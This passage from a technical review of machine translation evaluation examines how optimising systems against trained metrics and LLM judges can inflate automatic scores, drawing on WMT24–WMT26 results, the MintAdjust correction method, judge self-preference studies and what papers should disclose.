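The automatic and human rankings already differed in 2024. Tower-v2-70B, which used MBR decoding with COMET, came first in every language pair in the automatic ranking but not in the human ranking. According to *Findings of the WMT2024 General MT Task* (2024), the task covered 11 pairs, which annotators rated with ESA.

Losing first place in one human ranking is weak evidence of score inflation, because human rankings also depend on the annotation protocol. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares three sets of human annotations for eight translations, including a human reference and output from Claude 3.5 and a company called Dubformer. When the marked errors were converted into MQM scores, the human reference came first in WMT's ESA annotation, Claude 3.5 in a new round of ESA, and Dubformer under a new protocol called RATE. The number of groups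 that annotators could tell apart ranged from four in WMT's annotation to eight, one for each translation, under RATE. Small differences near the top of a human ranking may therefore reflect the annotators and their instructions more than the systems.

The evidence from Tower is stronger in combination with the finding by Pombal and colleagues that COMET favoured Tower more than human raters did.

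### Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25

The gap was larger in 2025. Kocmi and colleagues report that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it well below the top systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and beat the other models in 14 language pairs. The organisers conclude that automatic scores are biased.

Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in English–Czech, with a less extreme lead than in Egyptian Arabic. Laniqo is a smaller entry based on EuroLLM-9B.

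| System | CometKiwi-XL | MetricX-24 (0 is best) | xCOMET-XL | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | AutoRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | −5.5 | 0.639 | 89.4 | 83.7 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | −6.2 | 0.574 | 91.5 | 83.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.630 | −6.6 | 0.576 | 89.7 | 84.2 | 3.9 |
| Laniqo | 0.643 | −6.5 | 0.608 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 8.6 |
| Claude 4 | 0.606 | −7.9 | 0.522 | 83.0 | 78.6 | 8.8 |

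The LLM judges scored the first three systems almost equally. Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead came entirely from the trained metrics, with the largest margin on xCOMET. Optimisation against trained metrics would produce this pattern, though the scores alone can't show how the team built its system.

*Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task* (Guttmann, Rostek and colleagues, 2025) describes training on synthetic preference pairs followed by quality-aware decoding, a term that covers reranking and MBR decoding with metrics. In Czech, Laniqo had the second-highest xCOMET score of any system, but the GPT-4.1 judge scored at least 29 systems higher. AutoRank averaged the two assessments and placed Laniqo level with Command A and just ahead of Claude 4.

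Human scores for Laniqo and eight other WMT25 systems are available for English–Japanese, where Zouhar and colleagues tested contrastive ESA. The table lists these scores beside AutoRank values for two other target languages.

| System | AutoRank, Czech | AutoRank, Egyptian Arabic | Human score, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 | 5.6 | 83.2 |
| Algharb | 6.2 | 2.6 | 82.6 |
| (Human translation) | – | – | 81.3 |
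| Claude 4 | 8.8 | 7.6 | 78.9 |
| Command A, translation version | 3.5 | 4.0 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 77.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 7.0 | 7.5 | 76.1 |
| Online-B | 10.2 | 6.4 | 76.0 |
| Yolu | 6.3 | 5.4 | 70.8 |
| Laniqo | 8.6 | – | 64.5 |

Claude 4 and Laniqo were almost level in the automatic ranking for Czech but 14 points apart in the human ratings for Japanese. Yolu ranked above Claude 4 and Mistral Medium in both automatic rankings but well below them in the human scores. Like Laniqo, Yolu did much better on trained metrics than with LLM judges. In Czech, it had the second-highest CometKiwi score, after Shy-hunyuan-MT, but the GPT-4.1 judge scored 15 other systems higher.

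The comparison is only suggestive because it crosses languages, and a system can be good at Czech and poor at Japanese. It also includes a counterexample, Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter competition entry that did about as well as Gemini in the human scores. A small specialised system's high automatic rank can therefore reflect real quality.

### Other explanations for the gap

Competition entries differ in base model, training data and decoding method all at once. Nobody submitted a version of Shy-hunyuan-MT without optimisation against metrics, so the size of any score inflation can't be calculated from its fall in the ranking. Its opponents also included models many times larger, such as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

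Shy-hunyuan-MT was very good for its size. Kocmi and colleagues name it the best constrained system and report that it placed in the top group of its category in 10 language pairs. In Czech and Egyptian Arabic, the GPT-4.1 judge scored it more than 13 points above every other listed model with 9 billion parameters or fewer. The automatic ranking therefore reflected unusual strength for a small model, but overstated it by ranking the system as the strongest in the competition.

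English–Bhojpuri was the only pair in which Shy-hunyuan-MT did not come first in the automatic ranking. WMT used only chrF++ there, and the system came 21st of 35, with a score of 28.8 against Gemini's 40.6. The model may simply have been weak in Bhojpuri. The absence of neural metrics explains the result less well, because WMT also used chrF++ alone for English–Maasai, and the organisers' count of first places implies that Shy-hunyuan-MT won there.

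Trained metrics also mis-score systems that nobody is known to have tuned on them. In Egyptian Arabic, CometKiwi-XL scored Command R7B at 0.588 and Gemini at 0.552, while the GPT-4.1 judge gave them 59.0 and 84.5. Command R7B is also one of the models that copied large parts of the source text at WMT25. The test asked for Egyptian dialect, and the trained metrics may work better on Standard Arabic and penalise good dialect. Gemini's middling CometKiwi score in this language is at least partly the metric's error, so Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead over Gemini would look too large even if its own score were accurate.

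The design of the automatic evaluation may have widened the gap further. AutoRank scored each paragraph separately, while WMT's human evaluation took the whole document into account. The organisers point out that a system that translates each paragraph without regard to the others can therefore score too high in the automatic evaluation. They gave general-purpose models such as Gemini the whole document first and went paragraph by paragraph only if that failed. Participating teams could choose either approach.

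In the speech part of the test, the metrics compared translations with an automatic transcript of a video. A system that corrected an error in the transcript could lose points for departing from it, even though the translation was right. This would penalise the most capable systems most. Speech was also the hardest domain in the human evaluation, which the organisers attribute to these transcription errors.

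AutoRank's combined metrics fairly clearly failed to identify the best systems at WMT25, even with two capable judges among them. The evidence for score inflation is weaker. Optimisation probably explains part of the failure, since it would produce the trained metrics' preference for Shy-hunyuan-MT and Laniqo. But ordinary metric error and the treatment of documents and speech also contributed, and these effects can't be separated using the competition's results.

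### Optimising against the judges

WMT added LLM judges to AutoRank partly to reduce the bias towards systems that rerank with trained metrics. This works only if teams do not also optimise against the judges. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* notes that some participants, whom it does not name, had used GEMBA-ESA, one of these judges, directly as a reward. Its scores for their systems are therefore subject to the same kind of bias.

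By 2026 some systems used LLM judges at almost every stage. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry from Cohere, which also makes Command A, and discloses that the entry's main author is one of the competition's organisers. To make training data, Cohere translated source texts with the best-performing expert model for each language and kept only translations with a GEMBA-ESA score above 70. For preference training, a judge marked errors in the model's own draft and another model corrected them, stopping when the judge found no major error or after ten rounds. The corrected text became the chosen translation and the draft the rejected one. Cohere then used reinforcement learning with an LLM judge as the reward, followed by a short second round of preference training.

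Cohere tracked progress on the WMT25 test set with GEMBA-ESA, averaged over 14 languages.

| Training step completed | GEMBA-ESA score |
|---|---|
| General instruction training | 71.3 |
| Translation training on selected data | 76.2 |
| Preference training | 80.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a judge | 80.0 |
| Second, lighter preference training | 81.8 |

The step that used a judge as its reward was the only one that didn't raise the judge-based score. Cohere says this step improved some scores, especially for adequacy, but worsened translation quality in several low-resource languages because the judge was unreliable in those languages. The last step was meant to reverse this decline. An average over well-supported languages alone would not have shown it.

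North Small Translate may show the reverse of the WMT25 pattern. It shares its foundation with Command A+, a general model. On the WMT26 test set it scored 83.6 with a GEMBA judge, 7.1 points more than Command A+ and 15 more than Google Translate. On an older test set, its xCOMET score was 80.6, slightly below Command A+ at 81.0 and Google Translate at 80.8. The different test sets explain some of this disagreement, and the judge's scores may reflect real improvements that xCOMET misses, since judges agreed far better with people at WMT26. But a developer who selects data and trains with LLM judges can no longer treat another LLM judge's score as independent confirmation.

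In early evaluations, people found that this model had trouble with tone, formality and idioms, faults that the judges had not removed. Cohere created special training data for each. Much of the idiom data again consisted of translations that an LLM judge had approved. For the competition, the team did not use MBR decoding or any other selection among outputs.

Other teams used judges to choose the final translation. The entry by Wu and colleagues picked translations by pairwise comparison, and its prompt told the judge to ignore the candidates' order and length. This instruction targets two known biases, but the judge may not follow it.

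How Tencent's newer models rank can depend on the judge. *Hy-MT3* reports that the company's own judge, TransRubric, scored Gemini 4 Argon above the largest Hy-MT3 model on WMT26 texts, 87.10 to 85.63. A GEMBA judge running on a different language model put the Hy-MT3 model ahead, 81.07 to 79.19. Both judges had access to the references.

### How WMT26 changed the human evaluation

In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) told prospective participants that automatic metrics would no longer be used to reduce the number of systems before human evaluation. WMT (2026) announced in its plan for the year that people would rate every submitted system, except obviously broken ones and perhaps the weakest unconstrained systems if too many teams entered. It also said that it would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

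This prevents an underrated system from going unseen. It also means that WMT26 has no official automatic ranking to compare with the human one, so the kind of reversal that affected Tower-v2 and Shy-hunyuan-MT can't recur in the same form. Metric scores can still be badly wrong for individual systems, as chrF's was for GPT-5.5, which had supplied many of the pseudo-references.

Rating everything takes more work, and WMT planned to reduce it through dynamic sampling. Annotators see all systems at first, then see the weaker ones less and less often. Most of the ratings therefore go to the systems that are hardest to separate, and scores at the bottom of the table are less precise. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the conference programme, lists the resulting paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

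"Contrastive" refers to the side-by-side protocol from the Japanese trial by Zouhar and colleagues. Professional translators rated 97 segments from 38 documents in steps of five, seeing one to four translations at a time. The number of translations shown affected the middle of the ranking more than its ends. The human translation came fifth when translations were shown one at a time and third when they were shown three at a time. Gemini and Algharb swapped first place in one of the four versions, but Yolu and Laniqo always came in the last two places.

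The trial tested for three biases that side-by-side rating could introduce. A translation's position on the screen hardly affected its score. Having similar translations next to it lowered its score by only 0.2 points on average. A better translation lowered the scores of the others very slightly but consistently.

The last effect could interact with dynamic sampling. As weaker systems drop out, the remaining ones appear more often beside strong competitors, which should lower their scores a little. A weak system rated mainly in the early rounds would have appeared beside weaker competitors on average. The effect found in the trial is far too small to explain a fall like Laniqo's, but it could matter when two systems are less than a point apart.

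## Checks made with other automatic metrics

A developer who trains a new version every few days can't ask translators to rate each one, and usually checks an optimised system by scoring it with other automatic metrics. WMT can use translators' ratings because it compares systems only once a year.

### Holding a metric out

A held-out metric is one the developer uses only for evaluation. Tan and colleagues followed this practice in their reranking study to limit metric interference, using CometKiwi only to choose among candidates.

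A held-out metric is a sound check only if its errors are unrelated to those of the metric used to optimise the outputs, and only if it is not itself used to select a system. A developer might train ten versions of a system with CometKiwi as the reward, score them all with MetricX and release the one that scores best. This selection inflates the released version's MetricX score, as reranking would. The inflation should be smaller than in reranking, because an average over a thousand segments contains less random error than the score of one segment, but it grows with every version the developer tries.

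Gehrmann warns of a monoculture in which a few benchmarks determine what everyone optimises. He suggests that evaluation researchers switch to better metrics when they appear, as builders of reward models do. A new metric also has the advantage that nobody has yet optimised a system against it, although it may share errors with older metrics.

Pombal and colleagues tested held-out metrics on Tower-v2, the WMT24 entry that used MBR decoding with COMET. They compared Tower-v2 with every other rated system in 11 language pairs and calculated soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which measures how well the certainty of a metric's ordering matches the certainty of the ordering from human ratings. They then repeated the comparison with only the strongest rivals, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

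| Metric | SPA, all rivals | SPA, strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (the interfering metric) | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| AutoRank, combining the four held-out metrics | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |

None of the held-out metrics was more accurate than COMET, which was grading its own choices.

The repeated values in the table have a simple explanation. Let $p^H_j$ be the human p-value for Tower-v2 against rival $j$, near 0 if people clearly preferred Tower-v2. A metric that puts Tower-v2 ahead of every rival with complete certainty has a p-value of 0 each time, so its accuracy is

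$$\text{SPA} = 1 - \text{mean}(p^H_j),$$

whatever the metric. The values 0.8199 and 0.6476 are almost certainly this number for the two groups. They imply an average human p-value of 0.18 against all rivals and 0.35 against the strong ones. People therefore clearly preferred Tower-v2 to most systems but were much less sure about the strongest, and xCOMET's scores did not reflect that difference at all.

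### A metric from another family

In this test, chrF was by far the worst metric, although lexical metrics seem a natural choice for a check because they share less with COMET than other neural metrics do. Against the strong rivals, it scored only 0.4556, worse than a metric that treated every comparison as undecided. This is probably because MBR decoding with COMET moves the wording away from the reference, so chrF confidently ranked Tower-v2 too low, whereas COMET ranked it too high.

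Two neural metrics can also share errors that their average scores don't reveal. When Pombal and colleagues selected English–Chinese translations with BLEURT, COMET scores on individual segments were too high relative to chrF, though less so than after selection by COMET itself. The average COMET score fell slightly, which on its own would suggest that the metrics have little in common.

### Averaging several metrics

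Averaging metrics helped Kovacs and colleagues choose better translations, but it is much less useful for checking translations that one metric has already chosen. The best-of-20 example shows why. Metric A chose the candidates, and its score rose by 3.73 points, but the true gain was 0.93. Suppose that all metrics are equally accurate, that a "related" metric's errors correlate with A's at 0.5, and that an "independent" metric's errors don't correlate with A's.

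| Metrics used for evaluation | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| A itself | 3.73 |
| One related metric | 2.33 |
| Average of ten related metrics | 2.33 |
| Average of four related metrics and one independent | 2.05 |
| Average of one related metric and one independent | 1.63 |
| One independent metric | 0.93 |

Averaging ten related metrics is no better than using one, because the covariance of the average with A is the average of each metric's covariance with A. Averaging cancels errors that differ between metrics, but most of those already cancel over a large test set. The error that the metrics share with A remains. Adding a metric of a different kind therefore helps more than adding several of the same kind. If only one metric is independent, an equal-weight average dilutes its contribution.

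### Disagreement as a warning

Averaging metrics also hides disagreements between them that can be informative. When the smaller Qwen models began to write Chinese instead of Icelandic, every neural metric rose and the lexical metrics fell. But BLEU also fell in some experiments where people found the translations better, so a developer needs to know how much disagreement is normal.

Pombal and colleagues used the greedy translations of two Tower models as a baseline. A developer can make a similar comparison without human ratings by plotting each segment's change in COMET against its change in chrF, then fitting one line to the changes between two systems that weren't optimised against COMET and another to the changes that optimisation produced. If the second line is higher, the gap still doesn't measure inflation, because COMET may have detected improvements that chrF can't.

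Metrics can also disagree because the test set has become too easy. In their report on Cohere's North Small Translate, Kocmi and colleagues had people rate the same strong system on the WMT24 and WMT26 test sets in nine widely spoken languages. On average, 24.0% of the WMT26 segments contained a major error, compared with 15.8% for WMT24. They argue that when errors are this rare, differences in xCOMET scores depend more on which wordings the metric scores higher. The annotators and competing systems differed between the two tests, and the error rate was lower on WMT26 for Korean and Italian, so these figures are only a rough guide to difficulty.

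### MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the interfering metric instead of discarding it. Their method, MintAdjust, estimates the score the metric would have given a translation if nobody had optimised against that metric. It needs no human ratings and has four steps.

1. Take translations from a system that the metric did not influence. In the main test, this was Tower-v2 with greedy decoding.
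2. Score every translation with the interfering metric, COMET, and with a set of other metrics, here chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. Fit a regression $f$ that predicts the COMET score from the other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Theirs had 1,000 trees, each with at most four successive yes-or-no splits on the scores.
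4. Score the optimised system's translations with the other metrics, and replace each COMET score with the prediction

$$\hat{q}_{\text{adjusted}} = f(\text{chrF}, \text{CometKiwi}, \text{xCOMET}, \text{MetricX}).$$

For example, suppose unaffected translations with a certain combination of scores from other metrics usually get 0.87 from COMET. If an MBR-selected translation with the same combination gets 0.90, MintAdjust records 0.87. It removes the other 0.03 whether that was inflation or an improvement that only COMET detected.

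In the WMT24 test, Pombal and colleagues applied step 4 to every system, not just Tower-v2. The adjusted ranking therefore depends only on the outside metrics, and COMET is used only to learn their weights. In effect, MintAdjust is a weighted average of those metrics, so it inherits any error they all share.

This also follows from the best-of-20 example. If related metric B is the only input, the regression has a slope of 0.625. B rises by 2.33, so the adjusted score for A rises by 1.46, which is much closer to the true gain of 0.93 than the unadjusted rise of 3.73. But the regression shrinks real improvements too. The adjusted score of a system that was truly 0.93 points better without any selection would rise by only 0.58. The optimised system therefore still appears to gain 2.5 times as much as an equally good unoptimised one, the same ratio as when B is used directly.

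MintAdjust scored 0.8278 against all rivals, compared with 0.8277 for COMET itself. Against strong rivals, it scored 0.6846, compared with COMET's 0.6775. This improvement of 0.0071 is small because, with about three strong rivals in each of 11 language pairs, changing one comparison from completely wrong to completely right would raise the average by 0.03. But MintAdjust had the best average rank across the language pairs of the eight methods tested, so its small advantage probably didn't come from one language. On single segments, xCOMET was slightly more accurate over all rivals and slightly less over the strong ones.

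The choice of outside metrics mattered much more. The table shows accuracy against all rivals. The plain average rescales each metric's segment scores and gives every metric equal weight.

| Outside metrics | Plain average | MintAdjust, trained on Tower-v2 without MBR | MintAdjust, trained on all other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four in the main test | 0.8190 | 0.8278 | 0.8347 |
| All available | 0.8334 | 0.8356 | 0.8356 |
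| Reference-based only | 0.8457 | 0.8512 | 0.8656 |
| Reference-free only | 0.8199 | 0.8199 | 0.8199 |
| Neural only | 0.8199 | 0.8225 | 0.8236 |
| Lexical only | 0.5605 | 0.6074 | 0.6505 |

With reference-free metrics, the result was 0.8199 whichever systems the regression learned from. A metric that ranks Tower-v2 first everywhere with complete certainty gets the same value, so the regression made no correction. If each of these metrics already puts Tower-v2 clearly ahead, reweighting them will hardly change the order.

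The reference-based group, which includes BLEU and chrF, did best. Neural metrics without these two did little better than 0.8199, so the lexical metrics probably supplied much of the useful disagreement, even though they were the least accurate on their own. A plain average of the reference-based metrics achieved more than half of the best improvement, so choosing suitable metrics helped at least as much as the regression.

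The figure of 0.8656 is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best result from 18 versions of MintAdjust, all tested on the same WMT24 data. Picking the best result introduces the same kind of selection error as picking the highest-scoring translation. Pombal and colleagues also tested only one affected system, which used one metric in MBR decoding. The results suggest that a varied set of reference-based metrics can rank such a system a little more accurately than the interfering metric can. They don't establish that MintAdjust works for systems trained on a metric, or that developers can use its scores to measure how much of a gain is real.

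The method also requires knowing which metric interfered and having translations from systems that metric didn't influence. Such translations are harder to find when developers filter most training data with the same few metrics. The method gives its best results only with independent references, which WMT did not offer to metric builders in 2026.

### When an LLM judge is independent

LLM judges look like a promising outside check on trained metrics, because they often disagree with those metrics and the best judges now agree with people more closely than the metrics do. Cohere found the same on its own data, where Kocmi and colleagues measured how often each metric ordered two translations correctly, using about 24,000 segments with human ratings in 10 languages. GPT-5.4 with the GEMBA-ESA prompt was correct 50.6% of the time, compared with 44.9% for xCOMET-XL and 43.7% for spBLEU.

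When developers have optimised a translation system against a language model judge, scoring the system with a different model and the same prompt may not provide an independent check. The prompt still specifies the same qualities, and the two models may have been trained on similar text.

A judge can also be biased when nobody has optimised against it, by favouring translations from itself or from related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this on tasks where a program can check the right answer. For each judge they calculated

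$$\frac{\text{share of its own failures that it marks as passed}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it marks as passed}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On a programming benchmark, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20 even though 97% of its verdicts were correct, so an accurate judge can still be biased towards itself. The bias was worst when judges compared two answers directly, which is how Wu and colleagues selected their WMT26 translations. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

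In translation, language-model judges appear to favour models from their own company only slightly. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that translates English sentences into another language and back, used small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as judges. It compared each judge's score for a model from its own company with the average score from the other two judges. The difference was 0.025 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and most of it came from the Google judge. This method can't detect a preference that all three judges share.

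Judges also differ in how much they favour their own model family. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges tended to score models from their own families higher, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than expected. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has no judge score its own output, but judges could still favour related models. A measured preference may also reflect a family's better output rather than bias.

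Optimisation seems a greater danger than the family effect in *M-GATE*. Selecting translations with the Prometheus judge raised the average grade it gave them by 0.52 points on a five-point scale, about 20 times the family effect. This is only a rough comparison because the judges and tasks differ.

### What Cohere discloses

Kocmi and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of how Cohere used judges in North Small Translate. Cohere used them to filter translations, build preference pairs, provide the reward and help choose the source texts. It translated monolingual documents with an early version of the model and discarded those whose translations a judge found largely free of errors. Cohere also used judges to label errors for training the model in quality estimation, and kept post-edited translations only if their GEMBA-ESA score improved.

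The final evaluation used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, without references. Cohere used one GEMBA-ESA prompt throughout the project, so training and evaluation used the same criteria. The prompt scores fluency and adequacy separately and averages them. The main text doesn't name the judges used in training, so readers can't tell from it whether they included GPT-5.6 Sol or a closely related model.

As a precaution, Cohere evaluated the model on the WMT26 texts, which came out after it was finished. This rules out tuning on the test set, but not tuning to the judge's preferences. The xCOMET-XL scores can't show whether such tuning happened, because they are for an older test set. With scores from both metrics on both test sets, a reader could see whether the model's advantage depends on the texts or on the metric.

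Two other results come from simpler measures. In a glossary test, a program counted how often the prescribed term appeared. North Small Translate scored 89.7, compared with 68.7 for Command A+. A program also checked whether translated files kept their structure. These checks don't share a neural metric's errors, but a model can exploit them too. Kocmi and colleagues noticed that a model could do well on their glossary training data by copying every term it was given, so they added irrelevant terms as distractors.

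### What Tencent discloses

*Hy-MT3* has no section on training, and Tencent doesn't say which metrics, if any, it used to filter data, provide rewards or choose outputs. It says it needed an evaluation method "both to measure progress and to guide model development", and the report's primary metric is TransRubric, Tencent's own judge. TransRubric may therefore at least have influenced which versions of the model Tencent kept.

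*Hy-MT3* reports TransRubric's strong WMT26 agreement figures with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the underlying model, but the paper's translation scores are averages from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5. Tencent tested that pair against ten annotators and found that repeated scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the annotators. This comparison favours the judge because it sets repeated runs of one system against ten different people. A judge can also make the same mistake consistently, and such mistakes are the easiest to optimise against.

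DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the TransRubric judge and one of the systems being evaluated. When allowed to reason before answering, it had the highest average TransRubric score of any system, 94.09, almost two points ahead of the next. It came fourth with the GEMBA judge, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but the top GEMBA scores were within 0.6 points of one another, so the lower rank is weak evidence of it.

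Tencent reports scores from both judges on most of the same texts, which allows a more useful check. On HardMTBench, a set of difficult Chinese–English texts, Hy-MT3 improved on its predecessor, Hy-MT2, by 7.55 points with TransRubric but by only 0.96 with GEMBA. The comparison with other systems suggests an explanation for this gap other than the apparent one, inflation on Tencent's own metric.

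| System | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT2, 30B | 81.38 | 88.84 |
| Tower-Plus, 72B | 82.12 | 87.34 |
| Gemma 4, 26B | 83.01 | 87.17 |
| Gemma 4, 31B, with reasoning | 87.28 | 89.54 |
| Hy-MT3, 30B | 88.93 | 89.80 |
| Qwen3.8, 27B, with reasoning | 89.24 | 89.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90.48 | 90.34 |

Hy-MT3's GEMBA and TransRubric scores are in line with those of similar systems, but Hy-MT2's GEMBA score is higher than its TransRubric score would suggest. The same is true of the two smaller Hy-MT2 models. GEMBA may have missed faults in these older models that TransRubric detected, such as omissions, or Tencent may have developed them with a judge similar to GEMBA. Readers can't tell which without information about the models' training. The disagreement between the two metrics would, on its own, have pointed to Hy-MT2, which is the wrong model.

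### What a paper should disclose

| | North Small Translate | Hy-MT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Metric used to filter data | GEMBA-ESA, minimum score 70 | Not stated |
| Reward in training | LLM judge, model not named | Not stated |
| Choice among outputs | None in the WMT26 entry | Not stated |
| Main evaluation | GEMBA-ESA with GPT-5.6 Sol | TransRubric with DeepSeek and Qwen |
| Second metric | xCOMET-XL, on other texts | GEMBA with GPT-OSS-120B, mostly on the same texts |

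WMT26 accepted only systems whose developers had filled in a questionnaire about their model, and it also required a paper. In the published instructions, the organisers ask developers to make clear which tools and training sets they used. The instructions don't mention metrics separately, although a metric used as a reward can affect the reported scores more than any single dataset.

To judge circularity, a reader needs the name and version of every metric or judge and the stage at which the developers used it, including when they chose between versions of the model. For an LLM judge, that includes the prompt and the underlying model. The reader also needs details that show how strongly the developers optimised against the metric, such as the number of candidates per sentence, the filtering threshold or the number of training rounds. Choosing the best of four translations carries a very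 different risk from training for thousands of steps on the same metric.

A paper should also report whether the judge, the references or the synthetic training data came from a model related to the system under test. The most informative results are scores for the same texts before and after optimisation, with the interfering metric marked and at least one lexical metric and a language check included. Developers who rerank should include the result without reranking. If they also publish the translations, other researchers can score them with metrics that didn't exist when the system was built, or have people rate the segments on which the metrics disagree most.
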